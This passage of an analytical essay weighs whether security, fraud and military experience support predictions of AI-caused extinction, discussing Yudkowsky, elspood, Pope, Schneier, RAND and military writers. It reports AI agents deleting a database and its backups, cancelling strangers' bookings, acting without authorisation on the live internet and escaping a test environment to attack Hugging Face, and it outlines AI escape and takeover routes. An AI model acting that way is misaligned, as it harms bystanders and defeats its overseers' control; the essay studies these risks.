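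Adding more safeguards helps little if a single flaw can defeat them all. Suppose a programmer hides seven keys in seven places on the same disk, and a thief has a one in ten chance of finding each. If those chances were independent, the thief would get all seven only once in ten million attempts. But a thief who finds a bug that lets him read the disk directly gets every key at once. If there is a 1% chance that such a bug exists and he finds it, the risk is at least 1%, and most of the keys add little protection. Barak's calculation that five AI monitors would miss only one violation in 32 depends on the same assumption of independence. Layers can still be useful in some cases. One reader of the dialogue pointed out that cryptographers split a secret key among several trustees, which works because corrupting one trustee does not corrupt the others.

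Coral's suggested exercise for learning the harder skill looks surprisingly like mathematical modelling. She asks Amber why an attacker will fail to guess a password, and won't accept an answer containing words like "hard" or "enough". When Amber gets stuck, Coral offers two factual statements: every password has at least 50 bits of entropy (in the simplest case, it is one of at least 2⁵⁰ equally likely possibilities), and no attacker can make more than a trillion guesses. She bases the limit on guesses on three further beliefs: the system rejects attempts less than a second apart, the attack lasts less than a month, and the attacker opens fewer than 300,000 connections at once. A month has about 2.6 million seconds, so the attacker gets at most about 780 billion guesses and has less than one chance in 1,400 of finding any particular password. Anyone who doubts the conclusion can check the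 beliefs one at a time.

Yudkowsky wanted AI researchers to do the same. They would state which systems their training method could produce and why none of those systems would work out how to kill its programmers, instead of saying "my AI won't want to kill anyone". He admitted that his own attempt was still too vague.

Yudkowsky also recalled in the dialogue a conversation about whether an AI might improve itself dangerously fast while running overnight. The other person thought this unlikely. Yudkowsky replied that a programmer shouldn't have to guess. He said the system should measure its own improvement, suspend itself after a set amount until a person has checked it, and use new abilities only once an operator has approved them. The design is then safe whether the improvement takes a year or a millisecond, provided that the check works. This is good design advice, but it doesn't tell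 us how probable a fast takeoff is, because an engineer can sensibly prepare for one without believing it is likely.

The second dialogue, *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve* (2017), is about organisations. Amber has invested in a company that is building drones to buy and sell goods in poor countries. Its founder, Mr Topaz, has no security plan and resents being asked for one. Amber hopes that a few tips will at least raise the chance of success by 10 percentage points. Coral answers that effort multiplies the odds of success rather than adding percentage points. If the odds against success are 1,000,000 to 1, improving them fivefold still leaves them at 200,000 to 1, while the same help would raise a 15% chance to about 47%. Coral also thinks that a secure version of a new product takes two years longer or 50% longer to build, whichever is less, so a careless competitor will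 reach the market first. The drone company represents AI companies, and the argument is mostly about whether people would prevent a disaster.

### How readers with security experience answered

Yudkowsky, a theorist, gave his own views on AI to Coral, an invented security practitioner in his dialogues. Some commenters who had worked in security disagreed with Coral on several points.

A former security consultant thought that even the example of the hashed password left too much out. Users still send their real password to the website every time they log in, so a fake login page or a program that records keystrokes can capture it. And if a thief steals the file of hashes, he can test guesses on his own computer, where the limit of one guess per second doesn't apply. At a billion guesses a second, he would get through all 2⁵⁰ possibilities in 13 days. Good systems use a deliberately slow hash,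 which makes this much harder. The consultant sketched a login method in which the password never leaves the user's machine, and said that cryptographers had already solved the problem. He found it depressing that hardly anyone used the solution, since browser makers and websites would have to adopt it together.

The most interesting objection came from a reader who had worked for a consultancy that helps banks and other companies prevent fraud, and had seen that fraud prevention could be a mess even at large, successful firms. Criminals have most people's credit card details, but banks reimburse the victims and treat fraud as a small annual cost. They would go out of business if their losses rose a hundredfold, but that is unlikely. If the security experts were right to be so worried, the reader argued, the world's financial system should be about to collapse. It makes sense to treat every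 flaw as dangerous when designing one piece of software, but not when deciding how much a whole industry should spend on security.

Another reader replied that a company with many small security holes should be unsure whether they will stay small. That is a fair point about banks, but AI may differ from banking in a more basic way. A bank can tolerate fraud because the losses are frequent, limited and reversible, so it learns from them what protection is worth buying. Extinction would be irreversible. The objection works well for most harms from AI, but it applies to extinction only if smaller failures come first and people respond to them.

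The longest criticism came from a reader who claimed no expertise in either security or AI, but had taken a university course in computer security. Yudkowsky suggests that the deeper skill may be largely innate, but the reader noted that marks on the course had a single peak, whereas an ability that people either have or lack should produce two. The reader also asked how Coral could be so sure of her million-to-one odds, since a person with a real security mindset would doubt her own model too. PayPal, for instance, succeeded largely by fighting fraud, although its founders had not expected fraud to be a problem.

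The reader also cited Qubes, an operating system that runs programs in separate compartments so that a break-in to one need not spread. Coral had insisted that you must make everything an attacker can reach robust, and Qubes seems to avoid much of that work. Someone who knew the project better replied that Qubes supports Coral's broader claim, since it had security as a main goal from the start and let security specialists make the decisions. He offered Apple's iPhone software as a better counterexample. He had never expected it to become as secure as it did, because he thought Apple usually put the user interface first.

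### Twenty years of failures

elspood's post is the best statement of the alarmed practitioner's case, because it argues from more than 20 years of attacking and defending real systems. It starts from a rule that elspood used to teach software developers: security doesn't happen by accident. If nobody designs a program to withstand a particular kind of failure, it will fail in that way when someone provokes it. elspood thinks the same is true of AGI.

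The post then describes an organisation that hired elspood to test its website every year. Each year elspood reported the same flaw, cross-site scripting, in which an attacker types program code into a form and the website later displays it in a way that makes another visitor's browser run it. The organisation responded by writing a filter to recognise whatever elspood had typed that year, and the next year elspood typed something else. The real fix was to encode text before displaying it, so that browsers would treat it as text rather than instructions. Coral would say that the organisation was relying on recognising hostile text and should have made that unnecessary.

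elspood does not think the filters were completely useless. The software industry needed a great many examples of this flaw before people understood what a proper solution looked like, and writing down one more example sometimes leads to the breakthrough. With AI, elspood fears, we will have to imagine the examples, because the first real one has a high chance of killing us.

After a decade of security work, elspood looked for ways to make whole types of flaw impossible. Such methods existed for roughly 80% of the flaws in web applications, often because developers could give up the features that caused them. For example, one kind of memory error disappeared from web applications when developers could no longer manage memory directly. elspood doubts that AI researchers would accept similar limits on what their systems can do.

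elspood's observations about incentives concern the people who would have to act, and the post gives examples of what support from leaders meant in practice. One employer threatened to dismiss any developer who marked a security flaw as closed without fixing it, and bonuses for managers with few defects and fast repairs helped too. But cases like TJX's led elspood to conclude that customers and other victims often pay for a company's poor security. A company developing AI could likewise take a risk whose cost falls mostly on everyone else.

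elspood also estimates that only a few non-trivial programs in the world could survive a year in which anyone who broke them would receive a million dollars. If we can't secure ordinary software after decades of practice, and aligning a superintelligent AI is far harder, then we should expect nothing less than "total annihilation" from an unaligned one.

### From insecure software to annihilation

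The evidence strongly supports the first part of this argument. Complex software has flaws that its developers don't know about, and determined people find them. In 2026 AI systems became good at finding them too. In an April article listed in Schneier's *Essays* (2026), Schneier and Barath Raghavan wrote that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview could discover weaknesses in operating systems and internet infrastructure that thousands of developers had missed, and turn them into working attacks. An AI trying to break into computers would have plenty of opportunities. Defenders can use the same ability to find and repair flaws first, so Schneier and Raghavan expect systems that can be tested and patched continuously to do best.

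The next part of the argument requires an AI that wants to do harm, or at least doesn't mind doing it. elspood argues by analogy that designers who fail to rule out a dangerous behaviour should expect it. But developers don't write a trained model's behaviour line by line, and models acquire many habits, including useful and considerate ones, that no designer specified. A web application that nobody has protected against cross-site scripting is almost certainly vulnerable to it, but whether a model will betray people if nobody has protected it against betrayal is an empirical question that experience with websites doesn't answer.

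Then the AI would have to use its access to computers to kill everyone. The only account elspood gives of how this would happen is the intuition already mentioned, where a client would have expected a working attack. Banks, hospitals and power stations have run on insecure software for decades, and criminals and hostile governments have broken into all of them without coming anywhere near ending civilisation. One possible reply is that those attackers were human, wanted money or influence, and needed the world to keep functioning, while a superintelligent AI might not. That reply may be right, but it comes from the theory of what agents want and from beliefs about biology, weapons and industry, rather than from testing websites.

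elspood says there should be no default expectation of anything less than annihilation, which works better as a rule about the burden of proof than as a forecast. Under that rule, engineers who want to deploy something dangerous should have to show that it is safe. People can accept the rule and still think that an unaligned AI would probably do limited damage. The claim also applies only to an AI that is both superintelligent and unaligned, so it does not establish how likely anyone is to build one.

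Much of the argument still holds. elspood gives good reasons to distrust a developer's assurance that its AI is safe and contained, and to expect companies to underinvest in safety when others bear the consequences. A reader who had given people a 90% chance of stopping a hostile AI should probably lower that estimate, but concluding that annihilation is nearly certain requires other kinds of evidence.

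### Does a trained network think back?

In a long reply to Yudkowsky in March 2023, Quintin Pope, an alignment researcher who put the chance of doom at around 5%, questioned whether intuitions from security apply to machine learning. Machine learning often produces results that surprise even specialists, and he thinks it is about as different from security as quantum mechanics is from bouncing balls. For example, engineers can often swap a component of a neural network without much effect, while swapping a component of a rocket may well destroy it.

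Pope's main argument is that security products face opponents who adapt to them, while AI training methods do not. Suppose a security product blocks 99% of new attacks. Attackers will study it and switch to the 1% it misses, and soon it will block almost nothing. Now suppose a training method gives an AI acceptable values 99% of the time. The training process is a mathematical procedure that adjusts the network to score better. It won't study the method and look for a way around it, so the method will work as well next time as it did before. Pope therefore regards such a method as very close to a full solution.

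The 99% is less comforting the more chances there are to fail. If companies used the method to train 100 powerful systems, and each had an independent 1% chance of going wrong, there would be a 63% chance that at least one did. Pope could answer that the other systems would help to contain it. The question is then, again, whether people with AI on their side could stop a hostile system.

Pope accepts that users constantly try to trick chatbots into breaking their rules, and that clever ones succeed, but he points out that the chatbot isn't trying to trick itself. Torture or starvation could make almost anyone behave badly too, and yet we don't conclude that everyone has bad values. Pope would judge a person or an AI by whether they seek out the situations that would corrupt them or try to avoid them. He also thinks training an AI is more like raising a child than defending a network, and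 says nobody would raise a child with a security mindset.

One commenter replied that the whole point of artificial intelligence is the intelligence. The commenter argued that a software engineer asks how a system could work, while a security engineer asks how it could break when something inside or outside it is "thinking back". On this view, a training method might look excellent only because the AI it produced cannot yet think about the method. Pope answered that the laws governing the training process don't think back. But he agreed that a misaligned AI would think back once it existed, and that a security mindset would then be appropriate.

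This exchange greatly narrowed the disagreement. Both thought that training itself has no malice, and both would treat a misaligned superintelligence as an opponent. They disagreed about how often training produces one. The commenter thought that most choices of training data and scoring will fail to produce an aligned system, so developers need to think like security engineers before they begin. Pope thought aligned systems were fairly easy to produce, partly because models first learn from vast amounts of human writing and so start out good at interpreting what people mean.

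Yudkowsky's dialogue offers a possible answer to Pope that doesn't depend on an adversary. When Amber says that security is hard because programmers face a clever adversary, Coral replies that this is almost right, but that optimisation matters more. Any process that searches hard for an unusual result can push a system into states its designers never imagined. Training searches for high scores, and a system can get a high score by cheating. This is a reason to expect that systems will find loopholes, but predicting that they will plot against people takes a further step.

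Reports from 2026 describe many cases of AI agents exploiting loopholes. *AIs as Modern Genies* (Raghavan and Schneier, 2026) describes an agent that hit a problem during a routine task at a company and deleted the company's database and all its backups. Another agent got its user into a full gym class by cancelling other people's reservations. Both completed their tasks in ways that the people in charge had not intended. Schneier also quotes the UK's AI Security Institute, which ran one cybersecurity challenge 122 times with several models. In 10 of those runs, an agent took unauthorised action on the live internet against real people or organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. Unless the institute ran Mythos 5 far more often than the other models, how a company trains and sets up its model seems to make a large difference.

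These agents behaved like attackers towards anyone in the way of their task, but they were not enemies of the people who built them, nor were they brittle code. This fits what Barak calls bounded misalignment. Whether an agent is hostile or only pursuing its task may not matter much to a defender, because a company under attack has to respond in the same way whatever the attacker wants. It matters a great deal for extinction risk, which depends on whether a system would keep working against humanity after finishing its task.

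### Schneier's own verdict

Yudkowsky and elspood both took the name of their method from Schneier, but he did not share their conclusion. In May 2023 he signed the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence warning about extinction, and within days he explained in *On the Catastrophic Risk of AI* (2023) that he did not think AI posed a risk of human extinction. He had read the sentence as a comparison, and agreed that AI belonged with pandemics and nuclear war among risks "worth taking seriously, but not something to panic over". He regretted overlooking the word "extinction" and decided that he should learn not to sign group statements. His case is a reason for caution in treating signatures, including those of the other security experts on the list, as evidence that the signers believe AI could cause extinction.

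In his 2018 book *Click Here to Kill Everybody*, Bruce Schneier describes fear of AI as a mirror of our own society and argues that most of AI's security risks already exist in simpler technology. Driverless cars, for example, share most of their dangers with any car that connects to the internet. He also quotes the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who expects us to meet annoying and grumpy machines long before belligerent ones. Schneier concludes that we will see new security risks coming. He does worry about machines that act directly on the physical world, particularly because of *class breaks*, in which one flaw lets an attacker into every copy of a system at once.

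This argument depends heavily on the belief that warnings will come first. Twenty years of breaking web applications led elspood to believe the opposite, that there would be "no fire alarm", so experience in security evidently doesn't settle the matter. Warnings had started to arrive by 2026, which favours Schneier so far, but they are useful only if people act on them.

On that point Schneier has become gloomier. Schneier (2026), in *The Anthropic “Fable” Saga Proves* (also posted on his blog as *Anthropic’s Fable and the State of AI*), compares AI to a genie that grants a wish in a way you didn't want. If you ask a friend for coffee, you don't have to explain that snatching a stranger's cup is unacceptable. You might have to explain this to an AI, and nobody can list every such restriction, so a creative system will find the ones you forgot. This is elspood's story of the yearly filter,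 with the AI as the tester. Schneier also writes that an AI system can be only two of fast, smart and secure, and he complains that companies make this choice in secret and ask the public to trust them.

In July 2026 two OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had been testing how well the models could turn software flaws into working attacks, and had switched off the filters that normally stop them from doing so. Fortune's *OpenAI's rogue hacking incident was a warning shot* (2026) reports that Hugging Face counted "tens of thousands of automated actions". Many security professionals blamed OpenAI more than the models. According to Lawfare, Dan Guido of the security firm Trail of Bits called the incident "a containment failure with the safeties turned off", and Jake Williams of IANS Research called it a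 massive control failure. Some asked whether the models had really broken out or OpenAI had made it easy for them to get out.

Guido and Williams were judging OpenAI's engineering, so we can't infer their views on extinction from their remarks. Their explanation isn't especially reassuring, because a leading AI company that can't contain a model during a planned test of its hacking skills is the kind of organisation elspood warned about. But if better engineering would have prevented the escape, the incident is weaker evidence that such systems are beyond human control.

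In *The OpenAI Hack Shows the Genie Is Out of the Bottle* (2026), Schneier argued that attempts at control are futile and that governments should turn to defence. Any regulation would have to be global, he wrote, and that "feels like an impossible prospect in today's world". He expected the AI companies' money to weaken even national rules in the United States. Earlier that month, he and the data scientist Nathan Sanders had written that society's greatest risk from AI was the concentration of wealth and power in the companies that build it.

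## The case from military and physical security

To defend themselves against hostile AI systems, as Schneier advises, governments need to know what an attacker would have to do and how long it would take. Military planners and the people who guard dangerous sites answer such questions for a living. They learn that plans usually go wrong, the enemy's as well as their own.

In April 1980 the United States sent eight helicopters into Iran to rescue the hostages held at the American embassy in Tehran. The mission needed at least six. One crew abandoned its helicopter in the desert after a warning of a cracked rotor blade, another turned back in a dust cloud, and a third helicopter reached the meeting point with failed hydraulics. With five left, the commanders called off the raid. As the force withdrew, a helicopter struck a transport plane and eight servicemen died.

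Suppose a planner had given each of the eight helicopters an independent 90% chance of arriving in working order. The chance of at least six arriving would then be about 96%. But all eight faced the same dust on their route, so their chances were not independent. Experience does not guarantee a good plan, since experienced officers planned this raid, but it does teach people to ask where the fuel will come from, who will open the gate, what happens if a part is late, and whether the people the plan relies on will cooperate.

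A theorem about an agent choosing between two exits leaves out the ways a plan can fail or be noticed, because taking the right-hand exit is a single step that always works. An AI that set out to disempower humanity would need electricity, computer chips, and people or machines to move things for it. Each of these needs is a point where the plan could fail or somebody could notice it.

How well a low success rate protects the defenders depends on how many attempts the attacker gets. If a plan has a 5% chance of working and any failure exposes the attacker, the odds favour the defenders. If failures go unnoticed and the attacker can make twenty independent attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds is 64%. Burglars rarely get twenty attempts on a guarded site because the guards catch them, but a program that can copy itself to other computers might get that many.

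### How engineers judge a guarded site

No site can withstand every possible attacker, so the authorities responsible for a nuclear facility first agree on a *design basis threat*, a description of the attackers its defences must be able to defeat. It covers how many people might come, what weapons and tools they would bring, what they would know and whether an employee might help them. The American agencies that regulate nuclear plants, build nuclear weapons and run the armed forces all use some version of this method. The description deliberately leaves out some possible attacks. For example, American rules do not require the operator of a civilian reactor to design it against attack by a hostile state, because defending against such an attack is the government's job.

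To stop the agreed attacker, the site needs sensors and cameras to detect him, walls and locked doors to delay him, and guards to respond. A steel door that takes ten minutes to cut through will not stop a thief if no alarm goes off, and an alarm is useless if he can finish before the guards arrive.

*Evaluation of Physical Protection Systems*, a chapter from an international training course, gives the standard formula:

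effectiveness = P(interruption) × P(neutralisation).

Interruption means that the guards reach the attacker before he finishes. Neutralisation means that they then defeat him.

Suppose the guards need six minutes to arrive. A sensor at the fence detects the attacker with probability 0.8, when he still needs ten minutes, so an alarm there brings the guards in time. A second sensor, at an inner door, can detect him only when he needs four more minutes, so the guards would arrive two minutes late. However good that sensor is, the probability of interruption stays at 0.8. If the guards win nine fights out of ten, the system's effectiveness is 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72.

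The owner can also use this calculation to decide what to buy. A more sensitive inner sensor would waste money. A barrier behind the inner door that delays the attacker by another three minutes would give the guards seven minutes after the inner alarm, which is enough. If the inner sensor also has a 0.8 probability of detecting the attacker, independently of the outer one, the attacker gets past both only once in 25 attempts. The probability of interruption then rises to 0.96 and effectiveness to about 0.86, unless an employee can switch off both sensors at once.

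The US government's Oak Ridge National Laboratory teaches the method with an imaginary theft that takes 130 seconds. The guards need 50 seconds to respond. If an alarm sounds as the thieves finish breaking into the storage room, exactly 50 seconds remain, which is just enough. If it sounds once they have gathered the material, only 35 seconds remain, and the guards will be too late. Trainees learn to split a scenario into steps and, like Carlsmith, to evaluate each step as if the previous one had succeeded.

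Site security used to be less mathematical. In an early report, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission wrote that assessing a site's protection against a particular threat depended on the subjective judgement of whoever reviewed the security plan or inspected the site. The agency had recently started a programme to build a simulation model that would help with these assessments. Its inspectors still rely on practice, and teams of mock attackers test the guards at American nuclear power plants at least once every three years.

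### When nobody can describe the attacker

Every number in the calculation depends on the design basis threat. The engineers estimate that the attacker needs ten minutes based on the tools they assume he has. If he had a tool that saved five minutes, the guards would arrive a minute late, and effectiveness would fall from 0.72 to zero with the same sensors, walls and guards. If the engineers thought there was a 30% chance that he had such a tool, they would put effectiveness at about 0.50. For human attackers, they can base the 30% on intelligence reports, past raids and which tools are for sale.

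Security analysts have no past raids by a superintelligent AI to study, and they cannot use one as the attacker in a drill. Detection depends on knowing what an attack looks like, and a system that hid its aims might look like a loyal employee until it attacked. An engineer can time how long a man with a saw takes to get through a door, but not how long a system much more intelligent than us would take to find a way round it. Neutralisation is no easier to estimate, because guards who can beat armed intruders may be unable to stop a program that runs in several countries.

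Assuming an attacker who can do anything doesn't help planners choose between defences, because every defence would fail. It is more useful to plan for the AI systems that exist, which people can test, and to revise the assumed threat whenever a more capable system appears. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission revised its design basis threat after the attacks of September 2001. This approach works for dangers that people survive and can learn from. With AI, it also requires developers to measure a new system's abilities before those abilities exceed the defences.

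An attacker's physical needs may be easier to predict than its intelligence. However clever an attacker is, it still has to move material, use energy and reach its victims. Defenders can therefore list the steps any attacker would have to complete, without knowing how it would think of them.

### RAND's attempt to describe an extinction

Michael Vermeer studies technology for homeland security, intelligence and the armed forces at RAND, the think tank known for its Cold War work on nuclear strategy. In *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, an article in Scientific American, he writes that pandemics and nuclear war seemed more real to him than AI doom. In May 2025 he and his colleagues Lathrop and Moon, a team made up of a scientist, an engineer and a mathematician, published *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*.

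RAND's *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* tries to refute the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat. The reasoning behind the hypothesis is that humans are too adaptable, numerous and widely dispersed. The report does not count the collapse of civilisation as extinction, because some people would survive it. It examines whether an AI could kill everyone through nuclear war, pathogens or climate change, and leaves aside whether it would want to.

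Nine countries hold more than 12,000 nuclear warheads. The RAND team concluded that some people would probably survive even if an AI launched them all, because there are too few to irradiate all the world's farmland, and even fires in the areas with the most to burn would produce less ash than the meteor that wiped out the dinosaurs. The team also considered how an AI might cause a nuclear war. A government might give it a part in launch decisions, or it might deceive the people who make those decisions or break into their systems. According to The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025), the report found "no plausible way" for an AI to cause extinction through nuclear war.

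Pathogens worried the team more. A disease that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and a few thousand might be enough to restore the species eventually. To leave only 4,000 survivors, it would have to kill all but one person in about two million. Isolated communities would also shut themselves off, so the AI would have to find and kill them by some other means. The team could not determine whether extinction by this route was likely, but could not rule it out.

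According to the report, ordinary global warming would not kill everyone, because people could move as far as the poles. But industry can produce gases that trap far more heat than carbon dioxide and stay in the air for hundreds or thousands of years. A few hundred megatons of these gases, less than the mass of plastic that people make each year, would make the whole Earth uninhabitable. The team called this a true extinction threat and a possible refutation of the report's hypothesis, though they could not say what an AI would add. Anyone who tried it would have to hide an enormous industry from international monitoring.

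Vermeer and his colleagues noted that an attacker could combine these methods, and that a few scattered survivors might die in the next natural disaster. They then listed four things an AI would need to cause extinction:

- the goal of causing it
- control over the physical systems that create the threat
- the ability to persuade people to help and to hide what it was doing
- the ability to keep operating after the people who maintain it were gone.

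An AI that lacked any of these four things would fail in its attempt. Present systems fall well short on the last, because power stations and data centres would soon stop without staff. Vermeer thinks it is plausible that somebody could build an AI with all four, perhaps without meaning to.

The study is less reassuring than its hypothesis. One workable scenario is enough to refute a claim that none exists, and the team may have found one. Even if all three routes had failed, that would have been little evidence about a fourth. It is reassuring, though, that each route requires a lot of work, which many people might notice.

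An AI may not need to have extinction as a goal in order to cause it. In War Room, the US Army War College's online journal, Lieutenant Colonel Patrick Sullivan argued that an AI could wipe people out without malice, by competing with them for resources or by protecting itself from them. This is instrumental convergence again, with extinction as a means rather than the final goal. Vermeer's team can fairly reply that the AI would still face all the difficulties they describe.

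Vermeer also rejects shutting down AI development as a precaution, because people care a great deal about its benefits. The study cannot support that conclusion, because it estimated neither the benefits nor the probability that an AI would try to cause human extinction. He recommends safety research, fewer nuclear weapons and better pandemic surveillance, and these make sense even to someone who thinks the risk is tiny.

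### Control without killing everyone

The Existential Risk Observatory, which tries to raise public awareness of such risks, published a reply to RAND in June 2025. It saw no reason why an advanced AI would limit itself to nuclear weapons, pathogens and climate change. It argued that RAND's researchers were trying to predict the choices of a mind much cleverer than their own.

Its more important objection was that conquerors seldom kill everyone. In May 1940, the Netherlands surrendered after German bombers killed about 1,150 people in Rotterdam, roughly 0.01% of the country's population of about 9 million. An AI might also take control through propaganda, or by using money stolen from banks to pay people to work for it. Once in control, it could take as long as it liked to cause extinction, if it wanted to.

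The 0.01% figure leaves out most of what made the bombing effective. The German army had invaded four days earlier, and the Dutch commander feared that Utrecht would be bombed next. German troops then occupied the country, while Dutch officials continued to do much of the administration. An AI would likewise need people or machines to enforce its orders, so it would depend on cooperation and supply. In another respect, the example understates the danger. Allied armies ended the occupation after five years, but if an AI controlled the whole world, there would be no outside army to intervene.

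One of the main obstacles RAND identifies, an AI's dependence on human labour, hardly applies to a takeover that leaves people alive. An AI that needs people to run its power stations can't kill them without losing its electricity, but it can gain from keeping them obedient. Its dependence therefore reduces the risk of early extinction but not the risk of a permanent loss of control.

A reader of the Observatory's reply asked why it had not offered a strategy that RAND had missed, since one good example would have been enough. The request was reasonable, because nobody can check a plan described only as "something we haven't thought of." But RAND's list was never complete, so it cannot set an upper limit on the risk. The study is good evidence that killing everyone would be much harder than stories about superintelligence tend to suggest, though it provides little evidence about the chance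 that people lose control. Lawfare's review of Yudkowsky and Soares's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* lists whether a misaligned AI would succeed as one of three questions the book leaves open, and RAND answered only part of that question.

### Trouble for the defenders

Defenders have to carry out plans too. In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, Vermeer (2025) examines what a government could do at short notice about a hostile AI that had already spread around the world. He considers shutting down the global internet, disabling electronics with a high-altitude electromagnetic pulse, and sending specialised AI systems after the hostile one. He told Vox that "people throw out these wild options as viable possibilities", and he worries that they give little thought to the practical difficulties.

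Companies already run their models in several data centres at once, and an AI trying to survive could copy itself to any other servers it could reach. Stopping it might then mean turning off large parts of the internet, which hospitals, banks and electricity grids also use. A leader might hesitate to do that until the danger was certain, when it could be too late. In the terms of the site formula, the alarm may come in time but the response may still fail. If someone thinks an AI attack is less likely to succeed because plans go wrong, they should also think that human plans to stop it are less likely to succeed.

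*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes another RAND exercise, run four times, in which participants played the US president's senior security advisers during a worldwide cyberattack by rogue AI agents. Each group had to work out what the attack meant for national security, discuss what to do and recommend a course of action to the president. Such exercises can reveal that nobody knows who has the authority to act, but they cannot show how likely the attack is.

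In *The AGI Rideout Strategy*, RAND's Frelinger and Mueller (2026) argue that the United States should put avoiding strategic disaster first, whatever course AI development takes. They would make the country's AI industry more resilient and prepare to counter an adversary's AI-enabled forces, without trying to win the race to AGI or slow it down. Defence analysts often take this approach when they can't agree on how probable a threat is, looking for measures that would help in most of the futures they can imagine.

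### Lindsay on judgement and salesmanship

Lindsay thinks most talk of AGI distracts from such practical work. He describes military decisions with the OODA loop, a cycle of observing, orienting, deciding and acting. Sensors can now observe more than ever, automated weapons can act quickly at long range, and AI can fill gaps in the data with predictions. But someone still has to judge what the war is for, what it is worth and what would be wrong to do. Lindsay considers this judgment as much a human task as it was in the Bronze Age, and expects automated forces to depend on people even more than earlier forces did.

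This is a good reason to doubt that a general could hand a war to a machine and get the result he wanted, but a much weaker reason to think that the machine would be harmless. The agent that deleted a company's database and all its backups did that damage without showing any judgement about what mattered. An AI taking over would also not need to satisfy a public or negotiate a peace, as a state at war does.

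Lindsay also considers who benefits from frightening stories. Scholars of international relations call it *securitisation* when people present an issue as a security threat to win attention or money for it. Lindsay saw this happen with cyberattacks, where officials and companies talked about catastrophic cyberwar while the everyday problem was espionage. He sees the same incentives in AI. Leading companies that call for safety rules may be putting smaller competitors at a disadvantage, and arms manufacturers sell expensive weapons by warning that China or Russia will win the race. The sums are large. Morgan Stanley expected investment in American data centres to reach $3 trillion by 2029.

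These incentives are a good reason to ask people who profit from alarm for better evidence, but they do not show that the alarm is mistaken. Companies also profit when their customers feel safe. The incentives explain even less about why people outside the industry are alarmed. The philosopher Huw Price makes this point in his endorsement of Yudkowsky and Soares, who do not work for AI companies and were warning about AI before the industry took its present form.

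Lindsay also accuses the literature of contradicting itself. His main example is a book by Henry Kissinger, Eric Schmidt and Craig Mundie, who write that AI leaves leaders unable to trust their most reliable intelligence, but also that it lets machines kill with great precision and little uncertainty. He points out that a logician can derive anything from a contradiction. But both claims could be true of different sides in the same war, if one side could not trust its intelligence and the other could.

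His estimate that AGI has approximately no chance of appearing by 2041 is harder to accept. He has always expected machines to outperform people at many specific tasks, as they do at chess and Go, so he could treat the mathematical and hacking achievements of 2026 as further examples. But a chess program can only play chess, while the Anthropic model that found flaws thousands of developers had missed can also write an essay or explain a contract. That range of abilities is evidence against a probability near zero, even though the model does not exceed people at every kind of thinking.

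Suppose someone began with odds of 1,000 to 1 against AGI by 2041 and thought results like these were ten times more likely if AGI was on its way than if it was not. Their odds should shorten to 100 to 1. The factor of ten is a guess, but only a factor close to 1 would justify leaving the odds almost unchanged, and few people who guard nuclear sites would ignore a 1% chance of catastrophe. Lindsay has some reason to complain that forecasts such as *AI 2027* look more precise than their assumptions allow. But he gives no calculation for his own figure, which he bases on philosophical views about what intelligence is.

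His definition of AGI also limits what we can learn about danger from the figure. A system could be far better than people at hacking and persuasion yet hopeless at raising a child or running a village. It would not be AGI in Lindsay's sense, but defenders would still have to worry about it.

### Officers who take the danger seriously

Sullivan wrote his article as a member of the War College's class of 2017, when few officers discussed the subject. Military analysts usually separate what an enemy will most likely do from the most dangerous thing it could do, and prepare for both. Sullivan thought the two were the same for a superintelligent AI, because it would improve itself in ways people could not follow and get past any barrier they put up. He relied on an informal survey at a 2008 conference in Oxford and on arguments from theorists, and he conceded that it might all be "ridiculous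 speculation". On a matter closer to his own profession, he correctly predicted that private companies rather than the armed forces would lead the development of advanced AI, and that their interests would differ from the state's.

Several former security officials have endorsed Yudkowsky and Soares's book, though not necessarily its conclusion. Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force lieutenant general and the first director of the Pentagon's Joint AI Center, wrote that he was sceptical that the current course of AI development would lead to human extinction, but that this view "may reflect a failure of imagination on my part". The commission that investigated the attacks of September 2001 also listed a failure of imagination among the government's faults. Despite his doubts, Shanahan wants governments to consider the book's proposals seriously.

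Suzanne Spaulding, who was responsible for critical infrastructure protection at the Department of Homeland Security, called the issue "incredibly serious" and told readers they need not accept the prediction. Jon Wolfsthal, a former senior official on the National Security Council, went much further and found the case for near-certain annihilation compelling. None of the three gave a reason that came from their work in security, though a few sentences on a book jacket leave little room for one.

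In *Strong Artificial Intelligence*, Zweibelson contrasts AGI with nuclear weapons, which do only what people designed them to do. An AGI might choose a new purpose and turn on the state that built it, perhaps without anyone noticing. He also thinks that officers put too much trust in theories drawn from wars between humans. A general who has studied Clausewitz knows how armies break an enemy's will to fight, but an AGI might skip the battle and destroy people's shared sense of what is real, so that soldiers never leave their barracks. Zweibelson calls this "phantasmal war". In one of his fictional scenes, 80% of Taiwan's people stop wanting to resist China almost overnight, and most of those who still want to seldom use computers or social media.

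Zweibelson does not explain how the AI would carry out the persuasion. An instructor at Oak Ridge would want to know how long it took, through which channels it reached each person, and who might have noticed opinion shifting. For his account of what an AGI could do, Zweibelson relies mainly on Bostrom, on Yudkowsky and Soares, and on Leopold Aschenbrenner, who wrote a widely read essay about the race to AGI. His combat experience does little to support those claims. His recommendation is also hard to reconcile with his fears. He wants democracies to reach AGI one or two years ahead of China so that they have time to make it safe, yet he accepts that the winner might lose control and that fear of losing the race could push people to take reckless risks.

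Zweibelson's military background is more useful when he considers how rival states would behave before anyone has an AGI. A nuclear-armed state might strike while it still could if its government believed that an enemy was about to gain a permanent and overwhelming advantage. This risk doesn't depend on an AI having its own goals or escaping human control. Lindsay disagrees with Zweibelson about almost everything else, but he also fears that leaders could start wars because they expect too much of AI. Such a war could happen even if Lindsay is right that AGI is not coming, as long as enough people in power believe that it is.

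## Two earlier disputes between mathematicians and practitioners

Fear of a surprise first strike also shaped American nuclear planning in the 1950s, when civilian analysts and air force officers argued about how to prevent one. Since the 1990s cryptographers have argued similarly about how much a mathematical proof can establish about the security of a working system. Neither dispute is fully settled, but declassified manuals, fraud cases and successful attacks now show much of what each side overlooked.

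### Bombers on the ground

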